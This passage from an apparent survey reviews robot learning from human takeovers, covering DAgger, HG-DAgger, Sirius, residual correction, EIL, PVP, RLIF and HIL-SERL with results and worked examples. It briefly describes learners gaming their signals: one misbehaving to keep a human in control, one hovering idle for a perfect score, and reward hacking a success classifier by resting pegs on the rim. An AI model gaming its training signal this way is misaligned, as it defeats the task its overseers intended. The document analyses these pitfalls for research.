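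Foster and colleagues also proved that interaction cannot improve on this in general. They constructed a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, where any mistake can be repaired with little loss, yet every algorithm, interactive or not, loses at least a constant times $T/n$ in expectation. In their experiments on a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer episodes did not noticeably increase the clone's shortfall, which agrees with the theory. The shortfall did grow with episode length in a bracket-matching task, which they attribute to the task itself needing a more complex policy. All the experts were neural networks, and each clone had the same architecture as its expert, so the assumption that the learner can represent the expert held by design.

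### What restores the advantage of interaction

That assumption often fails when the expert is a person. The peg robot's supervisor sees things that the robot's cameras miss, so there may be no setting of the network's weights that reproduces the supervisor's actions. Foster and colleagues leave the general case open but give a two-step example. The expert's first move follows a complicated pattern, and a simple second move repairs any deviation from it. A cloner has to learn the pattern, but DAgger can get the first move wrong and lose nothing, because it can learn the repair from a few episodes.

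Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) generalize this kind of example in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* Suppose a driver passes obstacles on the left or right by habit, and both are equally good. A clone has to reproduce the habit, but a learner that can represent the expert's value function only has to capture that both sides are equally good. Their algorithm, OVI, queries the expert for actions in states the learner reaches and never observes a reward. It searches for a policy that performs about as well as the expert under every plausible value function, working through the time steps in order from the first. They proved that OVI can succeed if the learner can represent the expert's value function, and that no method restricted to recorded demonstrations can succeed on that assumption alone. In simulations, OVI outperformed cloning and DAgger, with the largest gains when the learner's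 network was much smaller than the expert's.

Foster and colleagues measure cost in complete demonstrations, but an interactive learner can request a label for one state at a time. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, analyse a version of DAgger that requests one label per attempt, at a randomly chosen step, and updates immediately. If one such label costs $C$ times as much as one step of an ordinary demonstration, their guarantee is better than the one for cloning at the same total cost when $C$ is well below $R/u$. In the 100-step example with $u=3$, that ratio is about 33, so a label could cost several times as much as a demonstrated step and still be worth collecting. In four simulated movement tasks with neural-network experts, the interactive learner matched or outperformed cloning on several tasks with half as many labels, though it gained less on the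 easier ones.

Robots' actions, unlike those of game-playing programs, are also continuous. A clone can choose the same button as the human in an Atari game, but it will practically never reproduce a steering angle exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) showed that the logarithmic-loss result does not carry over to continuous actions, and that errors can grow exponentially with task length. If every step enlarges a deviation by 10%, for example, 100 steps multiply it by about 14,000. This can happen even when disturbances to the system would die away by themselves and the expert acts smoothly. The proof uses two systems that are indistinguishable from the demonstrations. The right behaviour in one would destabilise the other, so any smooth rule the clone learns will amplify errors in one of them.

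Errors can also be reduced without a human in the loop. Simchowitz and colleagues found that errors accumulated less when the policy committed to a short sequence of actions at a time, or when it used a diffusion model, which can represent several distinct courses of action. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states also help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two of these remedies in more depth. Exponential growth is a worst case and does not always occur with continuous actions. Foster and colleagues saw no effect of length on the walker, which has continuous actions.

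Foster and colleagues list further exceptions. Interaction helps if the learner trains a separate policy for each time step, which is rare in practice. It can also help if the expert reveals how much worse each alternative action would be, or if the learner can deliberately visit an informative state that the expert always avoids. For a real robot under human supervision, several of the conditions that favour interaction are likely to hold at the same time. The theory therefore gives good reasons to expect ongoing correction to help, but experiments are needed to measure how much.

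### Letting the supervisor choose the moment

DAgger's third step is hard for a person to carry out. A 15-second attempt by the peg robot would need up to 150 labels, each specifying how far to move the arm in the next tenth of a second. Kelly and colleagues argue that labelling during the run also distorts the labels. A driver steers by feeling how the car responds, but when the learner has full control, turning the wheel does nothing. When control switches at random between driver and learner, the car seems to respond late, and people tend to overcorrect. The labels then don't reflect how the person normally drives. Labelling this way can also be dangerous, because a half-trained policy is controlling a moving car.

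In HG-DAgger, the human-gated version of DAgger, the driver takes the wheel when the car seems unsafe and keeps it until the danger has passed. Only the steps under human control are added to the dataset, and the next policy trains on all the data collected so far. The labels are more natural, but the driver provides none for stretches that looked acceptable. DAgger's bound assumes labels for all the states the learner visits, so it no longer applies directly.

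Kelly and colleagues compared the methods on a task of weaving between parked cars. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, whose performance became unstable in later rounds as the human had less control. They suspect that apparent lag degraded the labels. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the cloned policy collided once and left the road six times, DAgger's policy collided once and left the road once, and HG-DAgger's did neither. The researchers used only five obstacle layouts and caution that the road test is too small to be conclusive.

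Kelly and colleagues also used the moments of takeover to set a danger threshold. They trained several networks side by side, recorded how much the networks disagreed each time the driver stepped in, and took the average disagreement over the last quarter of takeovers as the threshold. In simulation, policies that started in states above the threshold collided about 12 times as often per metre as those that started below it.

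### Giving takeovers more weight

HG-DAgger discards the steps the robot took by itself. Keeping them gives the learner far more data, most of it good, but that data also includes the actions that made the supervisor step in. A policy that imitates all of it learns the mistakes along with the corrections, such as jamming the peg before freeing it.

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, addressed this with a system called Sirius. It was designed for robots that are already doing useful work, with an operator watching, while a new policy trains in parallel on the growing log. Sirius sorts every recorded step into one of four classes and changes how much each class counts in training:

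- Takeover steps make up half of the training signal, however rare they are in the log.
- The 15 robot steps before each takeover count for nothing. Fifteen steps are about two seconds, the reaction time that Liu and colleagues observed in their operator.
- The initial human demonstrations keep their natural share.
- The remaining robot steps make up the rest.

The weight of a step is its class's intended share of the data divided by its actual share. Suppose a log consists of 20% demonstrations, 10% takeovers, 5% steps just before takeovers and 65% other robot steps. The four weights are 1, 5, 0 and $0.30/0.65\approx 0.46$, so one takeover step counts about eleven times as much as an ordinary robot step. The policy learns by behaviour cloning, with each step's loss multiplied by its weight.

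Liu and colleagues tested Sirius over three rounds on two simulated tasks and two real ones, fitting gears onto shafts and packing a coffee pod. Its success rates were 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on real robots than those of the best earlier methods. One of those methods gave extra weight to takeovers but did not single out the steps before them. The operator needed to intervene less from round to round. Removing the special treatment of any one class made the results worse. The real-robot figures come from one training run per method and 32 test attempts, with a single operator who had to watch constantly.

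Liu and colleagues got a more surprising result when they limited the log to 500 attempts and discarded those with the fewest takeovers first. The policy did at least as well as with the full log, which held more than 3,000 attempts on one task and more than 1,600 on the other, and it trained in half the time. After a while, the policy seems to learn little more from attempts with few takeovers.

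### Learning a small correction on the spot

In all these systems, a correction takes effect only after the next round of training. Retraining is also expensive for a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large pretrained network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, published in November 2026, leave the large model unchanged and train a small network beside it. The robot executes the sum of the two outputs,

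$$a_t=a_{b,t}+\Delta_t$$

where $a_{b,t}$ is the base model's action and $\Delta_t$ is the correction, or residual. During a takeover, the small network learns to predict the difference between the human's action and the base model's. It trains after each episode with a takeover, while the operator keeps working, and a quarter of every training batch comes from the latest takeover.

Guo and colleagues proved that showing the small residual network the base model's action, $a_b$, undermines the method. The network's target is $a_h-a_b$, where $a_h$ is the human's action. A network that receives $a_b$ can subtract it, which leaves it to learn $a_h$, the complete human action. This is behaviour cloning with a very small network, in exactly the situations where the large one failed. They therefore give the network the camera images, the robot's position, and the size but not the direction of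 the base model's intended movement. The proof does not fully explain why this works, since a powerful enough network could often infer the base action from the images. The remedy probably depends on the residual network being too small to do so.

A second adjustment deals with speed. People slow down for delicate movements, and a policy that copies them becomes slow too. The training target therefore follows the human's path but keeps the base model's step length. For steps without a takeover, the target is the network's own output, and a penalty pulls that output towards zero so that corrections fade where nobody intervened.

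In the main test on a real robot, an arm had to insert three kinds of plug into a power strip. The base model, π0.5, had trained on five hours of demonstrations. Each of the other methods used two hours of human work:

| Method | USB | Two-pin | Three-pin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 0% | 10% | 20% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 retrained with HG-DAgger | 10% | 10% | 40% | 20.0% |
| HIL-SERL | 0% | 10% | 0% | 3.3% |
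| π0.5 with online residual | 40% | 50% | 70% | 53.3% |

Each plug had ten trials, so the averages correspond to 3, 6, 1 and 16 successes out of 30. The lead over HG-DAgger is large enough to take seriously. The HIL-SERL result is for this budget of human time and no pretrained base model, but the same learning method never failed in the final tests of the peg task.

A separate simulated task, placing a soft pad on a target, tested the theorem. The base model succeeded in 57.5% of attempts and the full method in 95%. When the small network also received the base model's action, success fell to 40%, lower than with the base model alone. Using the human's actions at their original speed gave a success rate of 77.5%.

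Guo and colleagues also applied the idea to GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model whose weights they could not change. After a person took over, a program added the robot's positions at the start and end of the takeover to the model's next prompt. On a simulated task of putting a mug into a microwave, success rose from 94.8% to 99.6%. They report that two or three takeovers were often enough to largely eliminate one type of failure, but that the approach does not suit fine movements that need constant adjustment.

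### The ceiling on a pure imitator

All of these methods learn what to do from the supervisor's actions, which suggests that a bad supervisor will produce a bad policy. The argument runs as follows:

1. Training rewards the policy only for matching the supervisor's recorded actions.
2. The learner has no other information about which outcomes are good.
3. With enough data and a large enough network, the policy will therefore act as the supervisor did in the states that the corrections cover.
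4. So it will perform about as well as the corrections in those states, and more corrections of the same quality will not raise that level.

The first premise defines pure imitation, and the theory above also assumes it. Every bound is on the gap between the learner's performance and $J(\pi_h)$, the human's own performance, and Foster and colleagues explicitly allow a poor expert. An imitator that makes no errors has the same expected cost as the human.

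The third premise has an exception for random mistakes. If a supervisor nudges the peg the right way four times in five, a policy that always takes the most common action will be right every time. Taking the most common action does not help when the supervisor makes the same mistake consistently, such as pushing harder whenever the peg jams. The survey *Physical AI* notes that more corrections help only if they are accurate and cover the relevant failures.

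The second premise is the weakest, because the timing of a takeover also carries information. Sirius uses this information when it ignores the steps before a takeover. The online residual method also goes beyond copying, by keeping the base model's pace where the human was slow. Both methods can in principle outperform the person who corrected them.

A policy's success rate can vary widely depending on who supervises the robot. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2024), in the journal version of *Robot Learning on the Job*, had 12 operators each give 50 demonstrations and supervise 150 attempts at a simulated task, picking up a nut and fitting it over a peg. They trained a separate policy on each person's data with the same algorithm. The best policy succeeded 72.7% of the time and the worst 44.8%. A policy trained on a mixture of everyone's data did worse than one trained on the same amount of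 data from the most successful third of the operators.

These results support the claim that better corrections produce better policies. They do not show that any policy had reached its best possible performance, since more data might have improved all of them. One operator controlled 19% of the steps and another 57%, and the operators' initial demonstrations also varied in quality, so the study cannot separate skill at noticing mistakes from skill at repairing them.

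Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a peg-insertion robot jams in 40% of attempts and succeeds in all the others. The supervisor notices every jam immediately, but their repairs work only half the time. A policy that copies these repairs perfectly will succeed in $0.6+0.4\times 0.5=80\%$ of attempts, no matter how many takeovers it trains on. If the robot could already free itself from 70% of jams, it was succeeding in 88% of attempts before training, so imitating the corrections lowered its success rate.

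If ignoring the steps before each takeover, as Sirius does, halves the number of jams, the policy succeeds in $0.8+0.2\times 0.5=90\%$ of attempts, even though the repairs are as bad as before. That gain is not assured, because Sirius removes the examples that led to a jam but does not train the policy to avoid jams, so the policy may still learn the same habit from other attempts. This supervisor is excellent at judging when to intervene but poor at demonstrating repairs, and a learner that copies actions makes little use of that judgement. RLIF instead treats the takeover itself as a penalty, so a well-timed intervention can improve the policy even when the repair fails.

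## Treating the decision to intervene as a reward

Noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. Luo and colleagues base their method, RLIF, on this observation. They give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a self-driving car would crash. A car that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment. It would do better to avoid getting so close, and the timing of the braking helps it learn this by showing that its driving went wrong in the previous few seconds.

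The steps just before a supervisor takes over were probably bad, and long stretches without a takeover were probably acceptable. Sirius simply ignores the steps before a takeover, whereas other methods train the policy to avoid the situations that prompt one. These methods differ in how much they still rely on the supervisor's corrections.

### Labelling steps as good enough or bad

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) introduced Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) in *Learning from Interventions*. They assume that the supervisor regards some state-action pairs as good enough. The supervisor leaves the robot alone while it stays within that set, even if they would have acted differently, and takes over to bring it back as soon as it leaves.

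EIL learns a cost $C(s,a)$, and the policy always takes the action with the lowest cost. Every recorded step puts a constraint on that cost:

- For a robot step that drew no response, $C(s,a)\le B$.
- For the robot's last few steps before a takeover, $C(s,a)>B$.
- For a step under human control, $C(s,a_h)<C(s,a')$ for every action $a'$ other than the human's action $a_h$.

The threshold $B$ is arbitrary, and Spencer and colleagues set it to 0. The training loss is the amount by which the costs violate the constraints. If a step just before a takeover has a cost of −0.4, it adds 0.4 to the loss, and training raises its cost. If a step where the expert did not intervene has the same cost, it already satisfies its constraint and adds nothing. EIL therefore learns the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable actions but does not rank the acceptable ones.

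The journal version, *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), analyses each part of the loss separately. The timing constraints alone are enough to find a policy that stays almost as close to the good-enough set as any available policy could, so in principle a supervisor with only an emergency-stop button could train the robot. Using only the constraints on human steps amounts to HG-DAgger, and the resulting policy may recover perfectly from trouble but keep getting into it. These guarantees require a convex loss, and the loss is not convex when the policy is a neural network.

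Spencer and colleagues then taught a one-tenth-scale car to take a sharp corner. They marked the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad, because the car's controller planned 15 steps ahead. The car stopped colliding after 223 steps of human control with HG-DAgger and 311 with EIL, while a cloned policy still collided after 1,680 steps of demonstration. Using the timing did not save human effort compared with HG-DAgger, but it made the driving smoother. The HG-DAgger car weaved, having learned mostly from sharp recoveries, and its jerkiness was 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for EIL and 0.0114 for the human driver.

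In simulation, a supervisor who stepped in too readily used up more human steps and kept the learner from making instructive mistakes. A supervisor who rarely stepped in gave the learner too little to learn from.

### High values for the human's action, low values for the agent's

EIL's designer has to decide how many steps before a takeover deserve blame. Proxy value propagation (PVP), the method of Peng and colleagues, leaves this to a critic. At every step under human control, the system records both the human's action $a_h$ and the action $a_n$ that the agent would have taken. Training pulls $Q(s,a_h)$ towards +1 and $Q(s,a_n)$ towards −1. All recorded steps, including those without a human, also go through the usual critic update with the reward removed:

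$$Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;\gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

where $a'$ is the action the policy would choose next.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent is driving straight at a parked car when the human swerves. Swerving gets +1 and driving on gets −1. The step before the takeover leads to a state in which the policy would drive on, so its value moves towards −0.9, and the value of the step before that moves towards −0.81. Once the policy has learned to swerve, the same two values move towards +0.9 and +0.81. Under this equation, the critic therefore stops discouraging the approach to a parked car once the agent has learned to swerve, which does no harm if swerving always works.

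Peng and colleagues explain that a reward of +1 for human actions and −1 for overridden ones fails because the system never observes what an overridden action would have led to, so it can use only the +1. The agent then collects the most reward by behaving badly enough to keep the human in control. In a preliminary experiment, the policy learned nothing, however much the human helped.

The main test was a driving simulator with heavy traffic, where a person supervised from a keyboard and the agent never received the task's score. After 40,000 steps, 14,600 of them under human control, the PVP agent reached its destination in 86% of unseen scenes. HG-DAgger succeeded in 5% after 39,000 human steps, and a method that gives extra weight to imitating takeovers succeeded in 47%. Without the update that spreads values between steps, PVP's success rate fell to 22%, so most of its advantage came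 from the steps that nobody had labelled. The gap was narrower in a second simulator, where PVP's success rate was 73% and HG-DAgger's was 47%. Peng and colleagues ran the rival human-supervised methods fewer times than their own, and they reported the best saved version of each policy, which tends to make unstable methods look better.

In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) applied the method to real robots. Their version, PVP4Real, adds a behaviour-cloning term that keeps the policy close to the human's actions. They trained a wheeled delivery robot and a four-legged robot from scratch. Each task took 2,000 steps, or about seven minutes of supervision within a 15-minute session. They compared PVP4Real with a policy trained by behaviour cloning on about 2,000 steps of human demonstration.

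| Test (20 trials each) | Cloning | PVP4Real |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot: drive along an empty corridor | 25% | 100% |
| Delivery robot: pass fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Delivery robot: pass a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Delivery robot: stop for a person who suddenly appears | 60% | 100% |
| Four-legged robot: follow a person through a sharp turn | 0% | 100% |

Nobody had demonstrated the sharp turn during training. Such turns can take the person out of the camera's view, which rarely happens in clean demonstrations but happened while the learner was in control. These results show that a few minutes of correction can be enough for simple navigation. The real-robot tests included no other method that learns from takeovers, so they don't measure how much the negative values contributed.

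Both versions still assume that the human's action is correct. If a supervisor pushes harder on a jammed peg, the critic learns to assign pushing a value of +1. Peng and colleagues report that poor human actions damage learning.

### A penalty for the step before a takeover

RLIF drops that assumption. The transition just before a takeover gets a reward of −1, and every other transition gets 0, including those under human control. There is no reward for the task itself. An off-policy learner maximises the return, so it learns to postpone or avoid takeovers. The supervisor's actions enter the replay buffer as experience, but the learner is not trained to imitate them. If a correction leaves the peg where the robot soon jams it again, the −1 from the next takeover also lowers the learned value of that correction.

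At first the critic has a reason to mark down only the penalised step. The next update reaches the step before it, whose target is $0+0.9\times(-1)=-0.9$ at a discount factor of 0.9. The step before that gets $0.9\times(-0.9)=-0.81$, and so on. If no further takeover follows, the values settle at:

| Steps before the penalised one | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value at $\gamma=0.9$ | −1.00 | −0.90 | −0.81 | −0.59 | −0.35 | −0.12 |
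| Value at $\gamma=0.99$ | −1.00 | −0.99 | −0.98 | −0.95 | −0.90 | −0.82 |

Suppose the robot tilts the peg, and five steps later makes a push that causes the supervisor to intervene. Tilting then has a value of −0.59. If keeping the peg upright leads to the same intervention only one time in ten, keeping it upright has a value of about −0.06. The policy therefore learns to keep the peg upright, even though the supervisor didn't object to the tilt when it happened. These values assume that the policy would make the same moves after the tilt. If it learns to free a tilted peg by itself, the supervisor no longer takes over and the value of tilting rises towards zero.

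Luo and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99. On their real robot an attempt lasted at most 50 steps, so a takeover at the very end would give the first step a value of about −0.61. With a discount factor of 0.9, that value would be −0.006. A high discount factor lets the learner find early causes, but it also lowers the value of many steps that had nothing to do with the problem. The learner can correct those values only by comparing with other attempts in which the same steps led to no takeover.

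### Silence as approval

All three methods learn from the supervisor not intervening, but they do so differently. EIL labels every step as good enough except the last few before a takeover. RLIF gives each step without an intervention a reward of 0, the highest possible. Peng and colleagues also describe the lack of intervention as a sign that the agent is doing what people want, but PVP sets no target for these steps, and their value depends on what came next.

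This matters when a supervisor looks away for ten seconds. EIL labels everything the robot did in that time as acceptable, and any mistakes stay in the dataset under that label. RLIF also leaves those steps unpenalised, but if a mistake leads to a later takeover, the critic propagates part of the −1 back to them. Otherwise, the learner can't distinguish a missed mistake from good behaviour. Under RLIF, a robot that hovered above the board would get a perfect return if the supervisor never intervened, so the supervisor has to treat idleness as a mistake.

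*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) models how interventions come about and uses that model to learn from steps with and without one. Such a model can treat the absence of an intervention as evidence whose strength depends on how likely the person was to step in, rather than as a yes-or-no label. How well this works depends on how accurately the model describes the person.

### What RLIF achieved

Luo and colleagues tested RLIF in 2023, mostly with simulated supervisors. Each simulated supervisor had a policy for acting and a separate value function for judging, so one could be much better than the other. The supervisor stepped in with 95% probability when its own action scored clearly higher than the robot's under the value function, and with 5% probability otherwise. In a variant, the supervisor took over at random.

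The tasks included turning a pen in a simulated robot hand and making a two-legged figure walk. A "10% expert" is a supervisor whose own policy earns 10% of a reference expert's score.

| Task and supervisor | RLIF | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, 90% expert | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Pen, 10% expert | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Pen, average of three experts | 78 | 35 | 54 |
| Walker, 110% expert | 109 | 107 | 54 |
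| Walker, 20% expert | 103 | 19 | 12 |

With poor supervisors, RLIF scored far above both HG-DAgger and the supervisors, but intervening at random times removed nearly all of the benefit. With the excellent walking expert, random timing barely lowered the score. This suggests that a learner can learn from a supervisor with either good actions or good timing, but fails when both are poor.

The set-up favoured RLIF in two ways. First, RLIF's supervisor used a separate value function to decide when to step in, while HG-DAgger's supervisor stepped in when the robot's action differed enough from the supervisor's own. The timing of the interventions therefore gave RLIF expert knowledge that HG-DAgger never received. Second, the learners started with 50 skilled demonstrations on the pen task and 10 on the walker. Behaviour cloning scored 54 and 44 respectively, presumably from the same demonstrations.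 On the pen task, the 10% expert's takeovers therefore raised RLIF only about 10 points above cloning, with wide variation between runs, while HG-DAgger ended up well below cloning. On the walker, RLIF's gain over cloning was almost 60 points.

People supervised the real-robot tests with a 3D mouse. Starting from five imperfect demonstrations, an arm learned to fit a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. It succeeded in all 20 test attempts after six rounds, which took about 20 minutes including resets and pauses. In a second task, it learned to hook a folded cloth and pull it open, and succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts after seven rounds. A program that scores the unfolding would be hard to write, but a person can easily see when an attempt is going wrong.

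### The theoretical case against a clumsy supervisor's ceiling

Luo and colleagues also derived limits on how far the trained policy can fall short. Let $V^{*}$ be the best possible expected return on the true task, $V^{\pi_h}$ the return of the supervisor's own policy, and $V^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$ the return of the reference policy behind the supervisor's judgement. The tolerance $\delta$ is how much worse an action must be before the supervisor steps in, and $\varepsilon$ is how often the learned policy acts differently from those two. Then

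$$V^{*}-V^{\text{RLIF}}\le\min\bigl\{V^{*}-V^{\pi_{\text{ref}}},\;V^{*}-V^{\pi_h}\bigr\}+\frac{\delta\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

$$V^{*}-V^{\text{DAgger}}\le V^{*}-V^{\pi_h}+\frac{\delta\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the best possible return is 10. The supervisor's judgement corresponds to a policy with a return of 9, but their corrections achieve a return of only 5. With $\delta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the last term is 0.5. RLIF then falls short of the best return by at most 1.5, and DAgger by at most 5.5.

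Both lines are upper limits, so a smaller limit for RLIF does not mean that it will do better on a given task. The comparison with imitation is also indirect, because the second line is proved for a learner that maximises the same intervention reward instead of imitating, under a supervisor who judges by the standard of their own policy.

A more serious problem is the assumption that the supervisor's own behaviour would never trigger a takeover. In the proof, the supervisor objects whenever an action is more than $\delta$ worse than the reference policy's choice, so their own actions must always be within $\delta$ of that choice. Over a whole run, these shortfalls add up to at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is 1 in the example. The supervisor's own policy must then be worth at least 8, so the example's value of 5 is impossible. The assumption therefore excludes supervisors who can spot mistakes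 but perform the task poorly, even though the method was designed for them.

The simulated supervisors satisfied the assumption in a different way, because they compared the robot's action with their own. Under that rule, a robot that copied a clumsy supervisor exactly would also trigger only the random takeovers. The intervention reward alone would give it no incentive to improve, and the theorem does not explain why RLIF so often outperformed its supervisors. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for the method than the theorem.

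### Do takeovers follow bad actions?

RLIF depends on takeovers being more likely after bad actions than after good ones. Luo and colleagues tested this dependence on the walker by training the supervisor's value function on data from worse and worse experts, while leaving the supervisor's skill unchanged.

| Supervisor's own skill | Best judgement (110%) | Medium (60%) | Poor (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
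| 110% expert | 109 | 86 | 79 |
| 20% expert | 103 | 67 | 34 |

The main results for this task used the best judgement. With poor judgement and poor repairs, RLIF scored below the 44 that cloning reached, though still above the 12 that HG-DAgger reached with the same 20% expert. The supervisor still limits how well the learner can do under RLIF, but through the quality of their judgement rather than the quality of their repairs. Spencer and colleagues found a similar limit in a car-racing game, where a simulated expert gave very different ratings to situations that looked alike. Both EIL and HG-DAgger improved quickly there and then stopped.

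People's timing varies even when they watch the same video twice. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed two operators 100 videos of robot failures, five times each, and asked them to mark when they would step in. More than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds, or 33 steps for a robot that acts ten times a second.

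A constant delay in intervening does limited harm because the critic still propagates the penalty back to earlier actions. Variable timing is worse because the same movement is sometimes followed by a −1 and sometimes not. GAINS therefore estimates the distribution of each action's possible returns and chooses among candidate actions by their worse outcomes. On a simulated box-arranging task, where people decided when to intervene and a trained program made the corrections, GAINS succeeded in 94% of attempts, which Zhang and colleagues report as 44% above RLIF. RLIF also did poorly at inserting a real USB plug. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the operators intervened late or at the wrong moment because their view was partly blocked.

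Designers can also choose which moments before a takeover to label as bad. *ValueFormer* (2026), a system that detects robot failures during operation, starts the "bad" label 1.5 seconds before the takeover to allow for the operator's reaction time. It leaves the 3.5 seconds before that unlabelled because it is unclear when in that period things went wrong.

The theory further assumes that the decision to step in depends only on the present state and action, but people may also react to what came before. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) models the supervisor as someone who steps in once accumulated error passes a threshold, which is higher for a distracted person. If each step adds an error of 0.3, the takeover comes after the fourth step at a threshold of 1 and after the seventh at a threshold of 2. RLIF puts the full −1 on that last step, although it was no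 worse than the first. If the robot made the same movement at the start of an attempt, the supervisor would not step in. A critic given only the current state cannot distinguish the two cases and learns an average. Giving the critic a short history of the attempt would help, but it would then have more to learn from the same few takeovers.

Newer systems often use the penalty as one signal among several. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to correct a frozen imitation policy. It subtracts 0.05 from the reward for the last step before a takeover, 0.03 for the step before that and 0.018 for the one before that, but only for the first two takeovers in an attempt. On an easy peg task, the full system reached 100% success in 8 minutes. Without the penalty, it reached 92% and had not settled after 30 minutes. With the penalty but without imitating the human's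 actions, it reached only 20% after 30 minutes. On this task, imitating the operator's corrections evidently helped more than the penalty did within 30 minutes of training.

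## Combining corrections with a reward for finishing the task

RLIF's reward depends only on whether a supervisor intervened, so a robot that hovers above the board forever can get a perfect score. A separate reward for finishing the task prevents this. It also lets the learner value a correction like any other action, by whether it led to success, without having to assume that the human's action was right or that the takeover was a punishment.

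### How HIL-SERL trains

Luo and colleagues built HIL-SERL, the system behind the peg robot, on this idea. Training follows the same loop as in the peg example. The operator typically spends around five minutes collecting about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure to train the classifier. The classifier is usually more than 95% accurate, and the operator adds examples where it makes mistakes. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the robot starts practicing.

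As with the peg, takeover steps go into both the demonstration buffer and the practice buffer, and each buffer supplies half of every training batch. Storing takeovers twice gives them extra weight. Suppose the demonstration buffer holds 2,000 demonstration steps and 1,000 takeover steps, and the practice buffer holds 20,000 of the policy's own steps and the same 1,000 takeover steps. The learner then draws each takeover step eight times as often as each of the policy's own steps.

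The critic learns from the same target as in the peg example, $r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')$. A slowly changing copy of the critic supplies $Q(s',a')$, so the target does not change abruptly during training. The policy learns to choose actions with a high $Q(s,a)$ and gets a bonus for randomness, which keeps it exploring. Neither update rewards the policy for matching the human, so a human action affects the policy only through what the critic learns from the action's result.

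The policy can therefore drop the supervisor's method when it finds a better one. Suppose the supervisor frees a jammed peg by lifting it and starting again, and the insertion is complete after 20 steps. With a reward of 1 for finishing and a discount factor of 0.97, lifting has a value of $0.97^{20}\approx0.54$. If the policy later finds a twist that finishes in 8 steps, the twist has a value of about 0.78, and the policy will learn to use it instead. If the supervisor pushes harder on the peg and never gets it in, pushing has a value of 0.

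The classifier is now the weak point. If it labels a peg resting on the rim as inserted, the policy can learn to rest pegs on the rim. This would be reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure.

### What HIL-SERL achieved, and against what

Luo and colleagues tested the trained policies 100 times on each of 12 tasks. The table shows five of them.

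| Task | Training | Success: baseline | Success: HIL-SERL | Time: baseline | Time: HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Clip a USB cable in place | 1.25 h | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Fit a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
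| Flip an object in a pan | 1 h | 46% | 100% | 3.9 s | 3.8 s |
| Average over all tasks | | 49.7% | 100% | 9.6 s | 5.4 s |

Every task except the timing belt took 1 to 2.5 hours of training. A perfect score in 100 attempts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

Luo and colleagues label the baseline "BC", for behaviour cloning, but on ten of the twelve tasks it was HG-DAgger. It started as a policy trained to imitate as many demonstrations as HIL-SERL had. The policy then ran for the same number of episodes as HIL-SERL, with a comparable number of human takeovers, and learned by imitating those too. It averaged 54% on those ten tasks. Live corrections were impractical on the other two tasks, flipping the object and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, so the baseline there used only behaviour cloning. It was trained on 200 demonstrations for flipping and 50 for Jenga,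 more than HIL-SERL used.

The baseline therefore had about as much human help as HIL-SERL, or more, but it lacked the classifier's reward and a way to learn from the robot's own successes and failures. The comparison shows how much more a learner can gain from corrections when it also has a success signal, not how much the corrections themselves contributed.

HIL-SERL completed the task faster because its discount factor makes earlier success worth more, whereas a policy trained by imitation works at roughly the operator's pace. The intervention rate also fell to zero with HIL-SERL but did not fall consistently with HG-DAgger.

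To see why the policies were so reliable, Luo and colleagues mapped where the arm went while learning to insert the memory card. During training, HIL-SERL's movements narrowed into a funnel leading to the slot, while HG-DAgger's stayed more spread out. Within the funnel, small random changes to an action greatly changed the critic's estimate, so the critic had learned which movements mattered there. They attribute this to the robot having practised returning to the successful path from many small deviations, including ones that no human had corrected.

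These results do not carry over to every setting, as HIL-SERL's near-total failure on Guo and colleagues' power-strip task shows.

### When a rescue makes a mistake look good

Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly taking over for long stretches that end in success. This causes the critic to overestimate the value of the preceding states, especially early in training, which can make learning unstable.

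The critic's update may explain how this happens. Suppose the policy jams the peg and would keep pushing, which never works. The supervisor takes over and completes the insertion in 10 steps, so the first human movement has a value of $0.97^{10}\approx0.74$. The target for the jamming step depends on the critic's estimate of the value of pushing, since that is what the policy would do next. The true value of pushing is zero, but the supervisor took over before the robot could push and fail. The critic's training data contains only successes from that state, so it may give pushing a high value too. If its estimate is 0.6, the jamming step gets a value of about 0.58, and the policy has little reason to avoid jamming the peg.

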